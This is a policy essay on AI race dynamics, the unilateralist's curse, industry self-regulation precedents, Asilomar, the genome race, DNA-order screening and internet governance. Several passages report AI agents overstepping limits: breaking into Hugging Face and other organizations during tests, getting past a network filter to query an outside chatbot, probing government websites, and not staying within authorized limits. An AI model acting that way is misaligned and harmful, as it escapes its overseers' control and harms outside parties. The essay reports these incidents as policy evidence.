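*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

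Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The size of µ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All n teams choose the same safety level s, so each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and beating a rival is worth se to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when se/µ = 1/n. That gives s = µ/(en), capped at 1 (complete safety), and the chance of disaster is 1 − s.

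With five teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, every team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. Because all five cut precautions equally, each still wins one race in five, but its chance of winning without a disaster falls from 20% to 8%. All five would be better off under a rule requiring full precautions, though each would be tempted to break it.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the outcome depends on the leader's lead, Δ. The runner-up can overtake by setting its safety level Δ below the leader's, which is worth doing unless the leader has already cut its own level to Δ/e. So the leader cuts to Δ/e and wins. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster when it wins.

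The formulas give these chances of disaster when e = 1:

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | µ = 2, two teams | µ = 2, five teams | µ = 10, two teams | µ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

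Extra teams usually increase the danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. Less enmity between teams never increases the danger and usually reduces it.

More surprisingly, teams in the model are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Frontier developers know a good deal about one another's capability because they can test one another's released systems, so the bottom row probably fits them best. However, the model covers only knowledge of capability. If developers could also check one another's precautions, they might be able to promise restraint on condition that the others also held back.

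The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that developers may need some kinds of safety to make an AI that works, and suggested adding a regulator. The model also allows only the winner to cause harm, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any developer had won the race. The percentages are therefore not forecasts, and the model is more useful for showing which changes would raise or lower the risk.

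### One optimist is enough

Developers who cared only about the public good could still release too much. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagined several people who can each take a step that affects everyone, and who each judge independently whether it would do good. If the step is harmful and each of N people has a probability p of thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one takes it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

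If five developers each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%. That leaves a 41% chance that at least one releases it.

This assumes that the developers' mistakes are independent, and they probably aren't, because developers run similar tests and hire from the same small group of researchers. If all five always made the same mistakes, the chance of a release would fall to 10%. If half of each developer's 10% chance of error came from a flaw in a test they all used, the chance of a release would be about 28%. But when the shared test did fail, all five would think the system safe, so none of them would warn of the danger.

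Giving the decision to a single body would also bring the chance of a dangerous release down to 10%, but nobody else would be there to correct that body's mistakes. A majority vote among the five would go wrong less than 1% of the time if their mistakes were independent, and about 5% of the time with the flawed test. Letting any one of them veto a release would reduce the danger further, but if each had a 10% chance of mistaking a safe system for a dangerous one, they would block 41% of safe systems.

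Developers could also correct for the curse themselves. A company that finds it is the only one willing to release a system should suspect that it has missed something, and Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much each agent should raise its threshold for acting as the group grows. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse does not automatically affect every agent. In a commercial race, though, being the only company willing to release a product also looks like an opportunity.

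The historical record is mixed. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. They give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* bases its case against them on this concession. Its argument seems a fair warning against applying their principle everywhere, but it is less persuasive for steps that could kill a great many people, because one bad outcome could outweigh many good ones.

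### What chemical makers and reactor operators did

Both models suggest that developers need a way to hold everyone to the same standard. Two American industries have tried to do this themselves, with quite different results.

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. The American industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. The programme listed over 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets and graded their own progress. It did not require outside checks, and the association had expelled no members for falling short.

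*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution. It used official reports of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. It weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

Companies that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to be members of the programme. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but from 1990 members' yearly rate of improvement rose by only about 2 percentage points, while non-members' rose by about 11. The evidence that members improved more slowly relative to their peers weakened once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they are cautious about saying the programme made members worse, but more confident that it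 didn't make them better.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership in a self-regulation program raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%, using a method designed to account for companies choosing whether to join.

The programme does seem to have helped the industry's reputation. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, by Barnett and King, found that after the industry began regulating itself, an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others. A company could apparently get that protection without reducing its pollution. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling gave a more favourable account, in which executives of leading companies put pressure on laggards at industry meetings. They may well have done so,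 but the emissions data suggest that it wasn't enough. The programme made independent certification compulsory only in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

The nuclear industry did better. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, American reactor operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which drew on well over a hundred interviews, describes appalling safety practices before the accident and a transformation afterwards, in which INPO was a powerful force.

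INPO sends inspectors to every plant, which around 2011 meant visiting 104 reactors at 66 sites every two years, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* noted in 1991 that INPO had no legal authority over the operators. But World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that it has persuaded operators to shut plants or delay starting them, and that insurers consider its ratings. INPO could also take concerns to the federal regulator. King and Lenox report that it had done this twice, and that in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

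People disagree about which of these factors mattered most. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports the view that INPO works by involving chief executives and having their peers criticize them in private, rather than through penalties. The effect of this peer pressure is hard to separate from the regulator's influence, since an executive may listen more carefully to a peer who could call in the government.

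Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, credits shared liability. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, all reactor operators must contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. But in 1979 the contribution was at most $5 million per reactor, so it was probably not the operators' main fear. They had more reason to worry that another accident would turn the public against every plant in the country.

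Rees's study had no comparison group, and federal regulators also tightened their rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say with much confidence how much credit INPO deserves. Unlike AI developers, most electricity companies were regulated monopolies at the time, so one that closed a reactor for repairs did not lose its customers to a rival.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | AI developers in late 2026 |
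|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects? | Members assess themselves | INPO's inspectors, with federal inspectors working separately | Auditors chosen by each company, and government testers if it agrees |
| What happens to a laggard? | Gentle pressure, with expulsion possible on paper | Criticism from peers, dearer insurance, perhaps a report to the regulator | No agreed penalty |
| Who suffers when one company fails? | All of them, through their reputation | All of them, through reputation and shared liability | The company and its victims, though the public may blame the whole industry |
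| Can rivals take the customers of a company that stops? | Yes | Hardly | Yes, and quickly |

### What AI developers have promised and done

Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that 16 AI companies were keeping eight commitments drawn up in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model parameters from theft. The researchers could count only what companies disclosed, so some of those zeros may reflect secrecy rather than poor security.

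The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* for summer 2025 gave no company higher than a C+ overall or higher than a D for its plans to control very advanced AI. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence, so it was unlikely to grade generously.

Anthropic made one of the most demanding promises in a 2023 policy, which committed it to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards for what its models could do. It dropped this promise in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

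This is close to what the race model predicts. In that model, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, so it can take precautions only when it is well ahead. Anthropic's change was arguably more honest than keeping a promise it expected to break. But a pledge that depends on a big lead gives no protection in a close race, where the danger is greatest in the model.

Anthropic and OpenAI both held back during the summer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* cover the pauses in August. Press Trust of India and Reuters reported on the events of September.

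| Who and when | What the company held back | What had happened first | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of training aimed at deployment; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Its agents broke into Hugging Face in July | GPT-6 Astra began reaching customers on 3 September |
| Anthropic, August | Outside tests of hacking ability, and several weeks of riskier training | Its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests | It released Fable 5.1 on 1 September |
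| OpenAI, late September | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | On 20 September an agent got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot | OpenAI said it would resume training only with more safeguards |
| OpenAI, late September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits | Google announced a new frontier model two days after the news broke |

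The pauses in training all came after something had gone wrong. The Associated Press linked OpenAI's September pause to a different problem, agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. The better examples of developers holding back before harm occurred involve releases. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of the results of its own tests, and Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to selected organizations. But OpenAI was under close scrutiny by September, and might have been less careful without the Hugging Face break-in.

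OpenAI's August pause had little apparent immediate cost. It lasted two weeks, a small fraction of the time by which the leading closed models are ahead of open-weight ones. Press reports put the company's annual recurring revenue at over $40 billion in mid-August and near $70 billion in late September. Those figures are uncertain, and they are weak evidence about the cost of pausing because customers were paying for models that OpenAI had already trained. A longer pause would cost more once rivals had better models to sell.

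OpenAI's pause did not lead its rivals to pause. Anthropic paused in August, but after incidents of its own. During OpenAI's difficulties, xAI released Grok 4.6, DeepSeek released a test model, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. The summer's events are some evidence that a developer will pause briefly after a frightening incident of its own, but not that one company's pause leads others to pause.

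### Slowing down together

On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating with other countries. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

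A rival quickly followed on the step that doesn't have to slow a developer down much. But no company can coordinate the pace alone. OpenAI had called for mandatory national regulation three days before Amodei's essay. The case for government help is that a voluntary slowdown binds only the companies that join, and the one that stays out has the most to gain. A government can bind all the companies within its borders and can negotiate with China.

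An agreement between competing companies to delay new products could also well violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A good motive might not make the agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that it could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

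Courts have some reason to be suspicious of safety agreements between competitors, who can also agree to be less careful. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big car makers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled. Antitrust rules also make safety agreements harder to enforce. King and Lenox name these rules as one reason the chemical association had so little power over its members.

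None of this prevents a company from pausing alone, and developers can probably share safety findings or adopt the same tests without much legal risk. The risk rises when they agree on release dates or on how much compute to use. Congress could exempt such agreements from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic, already lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence. Companies that follow these agreements have a defence against antitrust claims, so the Act might allow Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down together.

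A slowdown would need White House support, but in September President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Officials would also need to check who benefited from any agreement. Freezing everyone's compute at its current level, for example, would favor the companies that already had the most.

### What evidence would settle it

The best evidence would be records of how long each developer tested its models and which known problems it left unsolved at release. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could collect these records. Shorter testing whenever a rival caught up would support the race model. If testing time stayed about the same however close rivals were, the case for leaving restraint to the companies would be much stronger.

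A long pause by one leading developer, before any incident, would be a clearer test than anything that happened in the summer. Researchers could see whether its customers and staff left, and whether rivals slowed down or used the time to get ahead. They could then compare this with a government-imposed pause binding on everyone. If companies slowed down only under the binding pause, that would be strong evidence that voluntary restraint is not enough.

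## What biotechnology shows about self-restraint and private ownership

In 1974 molecular biologists stopped some of their most promising experiments before anyone had come to harm, and their rivals stopped too. AI developers have not yet managed to do this. In the late 1990s a company raced a public project to read the human genome, and an economist later used the race to measure how private control of a discovery affects the research that follows.

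### A pause that rivals kept

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. By 1973 they could put it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to give *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped.

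In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter by Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues, asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards. One type would make bacteria resistant to antibiotics or able to produce toxins, and the other would use DNA from animal viruses. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped to invent the recombinant DNA technique, so the limit also covered work they might have done themselves.

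Time's *Doomsday* found only one precedent for the recombinant DNA moratorium, in 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. The letter calling for the moratorium had no legal force, and many scientists protested. Yet the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed".

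Scientists gave up fairly little during the pause, because most of molecular biology carried on and they knew that a conference would soon review the restrictions. It met in February 1975 at Asilomar, in California, with 134 scientists by Time's count and 150 by the library's. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most of the work resume with precautions to match its estimated risk. These included physical precautions, such as sealed laboratories, and biological ones, such as using weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. A few experiments, including those with DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, would still have to wait.

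Scientists had therefore decided for themselves which research to stop and when to resume it. In *Reconsidering Asilomar*, Russo describes those present as "an elite group of scientists, policymakers, and journalists". Some lawyers also came, but nobody represented laboratory technicians or people who lived near the laboratories. The organizers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium.

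The narrow agenda probably helped the conference agree within four days. Asking how to prevent accidents was easier than asking who should be allowed to redesign living things.

### What public money could enforce

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned the recommendations into rules in June 1976. Its guidelines set four levels of physical containment, and universities had to create committees to review the work. NIH could withdraw grants from scientists who broke the rules.

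Some researchers soon broke the rules. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing to clone the rat insulin gene and used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet approved. The team later said it had destroyed the material and started again. In 1980, without his university's approval, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into cells from two patients abroad and returned the cells to their bodies. He lost some of his NIH funding. Scientists who needed grants had good reason to obey, but NIH was in an awkward position because it was policing research it also wanted to promote.

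The guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money. Companies generally said they would follow them, and NIH later offered voluntary reviews of their plans. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have covered everyone, but passed none, partly because many scientists lobbied against them.

By then the field had a commercial side. Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. Two years later, a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to take its experiment to a high-security laboratory in England. Genentech built its insulin gene chemically, which avoided the strict rules on cloning natural human DNA, and it succeeded first. Its advantage under the rules seems to have come more from its choice of method than from its being a company.

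### What one city added

Cambridge, Massachusetts, addressed the absence of both the public and companies. In the summer of 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for experiments at the second-highest containment level. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings at which scientists argued on both sides, and the city council asked for a halt to the riskier work.

The city then appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse and a heating-oil dealer, none of them specialists in the technology. They spent more than 100 hours on the question and in January 1977 recommended letting the research go ahead with some safeguards beyond NIH's. The council turned the recommendations into an ordinance the next month, covering anyone who did such work in the city, whoever paid for it.

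The city manager chose the board's members, so they were not a random sample. But they had real influence over a decision about a dangerous technology, unlike the public in Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution. They did not ban the work, though some scientists had feared they would. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted companies anyway, but the ordinance didn't drive them away.

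A city could do this because the hazard was local. If Cambridge made a frontier developer leave today, a model the developer trained elsewhere could still harm the city's residents.

### Two ways to own a genome

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with public money, mostly American, and aimed to read all three billion letters of human DNA. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, became another major funder. In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and the maker of the leading sequencing machines set up a company, Celera, to sequence the genome faster and sell access to the results.

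| | Human Genome Project | Celera |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A complete sequence that anyone could use | A faster sequence, sold through a database |
| Planned budget | About $3 billion over 15 years | Roughly $300 million over three years |
| Data release | From 1996, usually within 24 hours and without conditions | To subscribers first; from February 2001, academics could see the data free, with limits on how much they could download and on passing it on |
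| Commercial use | Free | By licence |
| First draft | Announced June 2000, published February 2001 | Announced and published in the same months |
| End | Declared complete in April 2003 | Put its data in a public archive in 2005 |

The public project's budget was ten times the company's, but it also covered maps, new methods and other organisms, so the ratio overstates the company's efficiency. The American government's genome institute later estimated that the public draft alone cost about $300 million.

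Celera and the public project each benefited from the other. Celera could download the public data every day and used it in its published genome. In 2002 leaders of the public project argued that Celera had therefore not shown that its method could work without that data. Celera's scientists disputed this. The public project relied on machines from Celera's sister company. It also sped up under competition, moving the target for its draft from the end of 2001 to the spring of 2000.

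### What Celera's terms did to later research

Celera sequenced some genes before the public project did, and its restrictions on each one lasted up to two years, until the public project sequenced the gene again. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared these genes with ones that had always been public. She looked at later studies linking each gene to a trait or disease, and at whether anyone had used it in a diagnostic test. Celera's terms reduced this research and product development by about 20 to 30%, and the effect lasted after the restrictions ended.

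Because the public project might have sequenced the most interesting genes first, Williams also compared genes first sequenced in the same year, and tracked research on Celera's genes once they became public.

She measured the loss against a world in which Celera's genes had been public from the start, so her result does not show that science would have been better off without Celera. In an invented example, a gene that was public from the start would have led to ten studies over nine years, and a 25% reduction would leave 7.5. Without Celera, scientists might have waited two more years for the sequence, leaving seven years of research and, at the same rate, about 7.8 studies. In this example, Celera's earlier start almost made up for its restrictions. The best outcome would have been Celera's speed with the public project's terms, which a government might have achieved by paying Celera to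 publish.

*How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) found that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later research or investment. Simply comparing patented and unpatented genes would have been misleading, because the patented genes were more valuable even before they were patented.

Sampat and Williams dealt with this in two ways. They compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. They also used the patent examiner as an "instrumental variable", as Ouellette (2015) explained in *Sampat & Williams on the Effect of Gene Patents on Follow-on Innovation*, her recommendation of the study. Some examiners grant more patents than others. If applications are assigned to examiners more or less at random, a gene whose application went to a lenient examiner is more likely to have a patent but no more likely to be valuable,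 so any difference in later research should come from the patent.

The two findings are compatible because Celera's protection came from contracts that restricted redistribution and from commercial licences, as Written Description's *Heidi Williams* (2011) noted, and not from gene patents. Patented sequences are published, and many academics work without checking whether a patent covers their research. Celera's terms, by contrast, affected whether researchers could get the information at all and share it with colleagues.

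An average can also hide important exceptions. Myriad Genetics used its patents on two genes linked to breast cancer to stop other laboratories from offering tests, until the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that nobody could patent naturally occurring DNA.

A closed AI model is more like Celera's database than like a gene patent, because customers can use it only on the developer's terms and outside researchers can't study its parameters. Williams's result is therefore a reason to expect closed models to hinder some useful research. Open-weight models close to the frontier should limit that loss. But publishing a dangerous model's parameters could endanger people, which publishing a gene sequence rarely did.

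### Who checks orders for DNA

Laboratories can order custom DNA online, and AI may make it easier to design a dangerous sequence. Many suppliers therefore compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they ask who the customer is and what the DNA is for.

Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body, have agreed on a common procedure for screening orders. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, an executive at a supplier that screens its orders, calls the system useful but "largely an honor system", in which a supplier that skips the checks may win the order.

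One careless supplier can be enough to cause harm, as can one optimistic AI developer. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out goals for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity work. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90% to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 10% of suppliers still missed dangerous orders, someone who tried seven at random would have about a 52% chance of getting an order past at least one. So they also want to keep buyers from finding out which suppliers are weak. Reporting suspicious orders to the police would help too, because each failed attempt would then carry a risk for the buyer.

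The United States first tried to strengthen screening through research grants. The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), required agencies to have the scientists they fund buy only from suppliers that screened. The Trump administration promised a tougher replacement and published it on 5 November 2026.

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the new rules require anyone with federal money for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, has verified. They must also check customers' identities, report flagged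 orders and keep records for eight years. New benchtop machines must not run jobs that the software has not approved, except for limited offline use.

NIST will test suppliers by sending them realistic trick orders rather than relying on their word. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

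But a supplier that sells only to private customers can still ignore all this, just as a company could ignore the NIH guidelines in 1976. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in Science, quotes experts who found other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that a terrorist could split an order into short pieces and spread them among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the new controls don't cover benchtop machines already in use, and that scientists can also alter DNA without ordering it. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would get the money for so much work in so little time.

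Several DNA suppliers have asked for a law that covers all of them. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined biosecurity experts in calling for one, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Such a law would put most of the burden on DNA suppliers and little on AI developers, so the AI companies' support doesn't show whether they would accept similar rules themselves. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes one such bill, under which the Commerce Department would require all suppliers to screen orders and customers. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to merge it with a House bill and pass the result early in the new session.

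A national law would still not cover suppliers abroad. ChinaTalk reports that about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules could spread anyway, because foreign suppliers want American customers. She also warns of regulatory capture, a reasonable concern when the industry is asking for the rules.

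The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025) found that national screening rules were inconsistent or absent. The proposed law would require sellers of risky products to screen orders and check who their customers are and why they need the product, according to IQVIA's *The EU's Biotech Act proposal* (2026). White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* adds that the law would cover benchtop machines. Unlike the American policy, it would apply these duties regardless of who funds the buyer. In June, EU governments agreed a position on a companion law about genetically modified microbes and organs, according to Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Agrees On Mandate On Measures To Advance Biotechnology*. The screening rules are in the main act, which was still a proposal when an Austrian parliamentary committee debated it in October. OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026) reports that Austria's regions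 object to giving the Commission ever more powers.

### What carries over to AI

Asilomar is good evidence that experts can recognize a danger early and agree to wait, but much weaker evidence that competing companies would do the same. The biologists formed a small community, and most depended on public grants. The National Academy of Sciences' edition of the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* lists two federal agencies, NIH and the National Science Foundation, as funders of the project. A biologist who waited seven months might lose credit for a discovery but kept a salary, whereas an AI company that waits may lose customers while still paying for compute.

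Governments also lack the hold over frontier developers that NIH has over the researchers it funds, because these developers get most of their money from investors and private customers. Anthropic's stock-market listing succeeded despite its dispute with the Pentagon, so refusing to buy from a developer seems a fairly weak threat. Controlling chips might work better, since every developer needs them, much as every laboratory that orders DNA needs a supplier.

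The idea of matching precautions to risk carries over to AI more easily. A developer can test a model on isolated computers before giving it access to the internet, and a regulator can relax rules that prove too strict. NIH relaxed its rules from 1978, as evidence grew that most recombinant DNA work was safer than scientists had feared. But AI agents may be harder to contain than a weakened bacterium, which does not look for a way out of the laboratory. OpenAI's agents got around the restrictions on their test.

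The genome race supports a public option only if it can compete with private developers. The public project could undo Celera's restrictions because it had enough money to sequence the same genes within two years. Switzerland's public language model, Apertus, is too far behind the leading models to put similar pressure on their developers. A government that could not afford to build a comparable model might still insist that developers give researchers better access.

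### What evidence would count against the analogy

Historians could compare the safety records of Genentech and other early biotechnology companies with those of universities that depended on NIH funding. If the companies followed the early rules equally well without any threat to their funding, the contrast between grant-funded scientists and companies would look much less important, and profit would be a weaker explanation for why AI developers don't pause together.

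DNA suppliers will soon provide a more current test of voluntary standards. Once the American policy is in full force, NIST could send the same trick orders to certified suppliers and to suppliers with no federally funded customers. If both groups caught them equally often, voluntary standards would deserve more trust, including in AI. If the suppliers without federally funded customers missed many more, the case for rules that bind every company would be stronger.

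To test whether the lesson of the genome race applies to AI, researchers could compare similar AI models, some closed and some with public weights. They could count the later studies and products that each model led to, especially when a developer released the weights of a model it had kept closed. If opening the model made little difference, Williams's finding about genes would be a poor guide to who should control access to AI.

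## What the internet shows about a state handing over control

The United States paid for the early internet, as it did for most of the public genome project. It then handed control of the internet to companies and a non-profit organization in stages over about 25 years. Because it gave up one control right at a time, the history gives some idea of how much each right mattered.

### From a military network to a private one

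In the 1960s, the Defense Department's research agency began paying for ARPANET, the first of the networks that became the internet. In the 1970s it also funded the protocols (shared technical rules) that let separate networks exchange data. The agency managed the system, and most users were researchers. Jon Postel, who began as a graduate student, kept the list of names and addresses under a government contract.

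The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds basic research, then paid for a faster civilian network called NSFNET. IBM, the phone company MCI and a university consortium called Merit built it, and it eventually connected more than 4,000 research and educational institutions, according to NTIA's *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998). Analysys Mason's *This year marks the 30th anniversary of the fully commercial internet* reports that NSFNET started at the speed of a dial-up modem in 1986 and was about 800 times faster by 1991. Research networks used it for free.

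Because taxpayers were paying, NSF limited what people could send over the backbone, the long-distance part of the network. The policy, reproduced in Living Internet's *Acceptable Use Policy*, ruled out most for-profit activity. A company could announce a new product for researchers but could not advertise it. The regional networks that connected to the backbone could write their own rules.

Companies that wanted to carry business traffic therefore had to bypass the backbone, and in 1991 they set up an exchange to pass traffic to one another directly. NSF relaxed its policy in steps. Curran (2015), in *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*, recalled significant changes in both 1991 and 1992, which may be why histories disagree about the date. Congress gave NSF clear authority to allow commercial activity in 1992. By 1995 private carriers could do all of the backbone's work and universities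 could buy service from them, so NSF had little reason to keep paying for the backbone and shut it down.

NSF did not tell the carriers how to connect with one another or what to charge. The Internet Society's *Happy Birthday, Backbone* traces the lack of rules on these matters to NSF's choices, which also influenced the federal communications regulator. Along with the business, the carriers gained control over whatever NSF had left unspecified.

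### Why names took longer

Names and addresses were harder to hand over because everyone has to use the same list. The domain name system translates a name such as wikipedia.org into the number of a particular computer. The root zone, at the top of this system, lists endings such as .com and .org and who runs each one. If two organizations published conflicting lists, the same name could lead to different websites.

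In 1998 Postel was still handing out blocks of addresses under a military contract. A company called Network Solutions had an agreement with NSF to register all names ending in .com, .org and .net, and had no competitors. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, gave six reasons for change:

- People were unhappy about the lack of competition.
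- Trademark owners and domain holders had no cheap way to settle disputes.
- Businesses wanted more formal management.
- A growing share of users lived outside the United States and wanted a say.
- Nobody accountable to users was deciding whether to add new endings.
- Research agencies no longer seemed the right bodies to fund and direct a commercial system.

An earlier plan by engineers and the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports internet standards, had failed partly because businesses felt left out. The government then invited the private sector to form a non-profit, and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), based in California, took on the work later that year.

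But the Commerce Department kept the power to award ICANN's contract to someone else, and it had to approve every change to the root zone. It had planned to withdraw by September 2000 but stayed 16 years longer. In theory it could have refused to list another country's domain. It never did, but by Pettit's standard foreign users still depended on American goodwill. The department also used its influence informally. In 2005 it and some other governments asked ICANN to delay a proposed .xxx domain for pornography. ICANN rejected the domain in 2007 and approved it in 2011.

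Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance made this arrangement harder to defend abroad. In March 2014, NTIA asked ICANN to bring interested groups together and plan a handover, according to ARIN's *NTIA Announces Intention to Allow the IANA Functions Contract to Expire* (2016). NTIA said it would reject any plan that put governments in charge. Some members of Congress called the handover a giveaway that could help authoritarian regimes, and four states sued. A federal court in Texas refused to stop the handover, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016, according to NTIA's *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract* (2016).

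| Control right | ARPANET, mid-1980s | NSFNET, 1990 | 2000 | Since October 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own or pay for the main network | Defense Department | NSF, with its partners | Private carriers | Private carriers |
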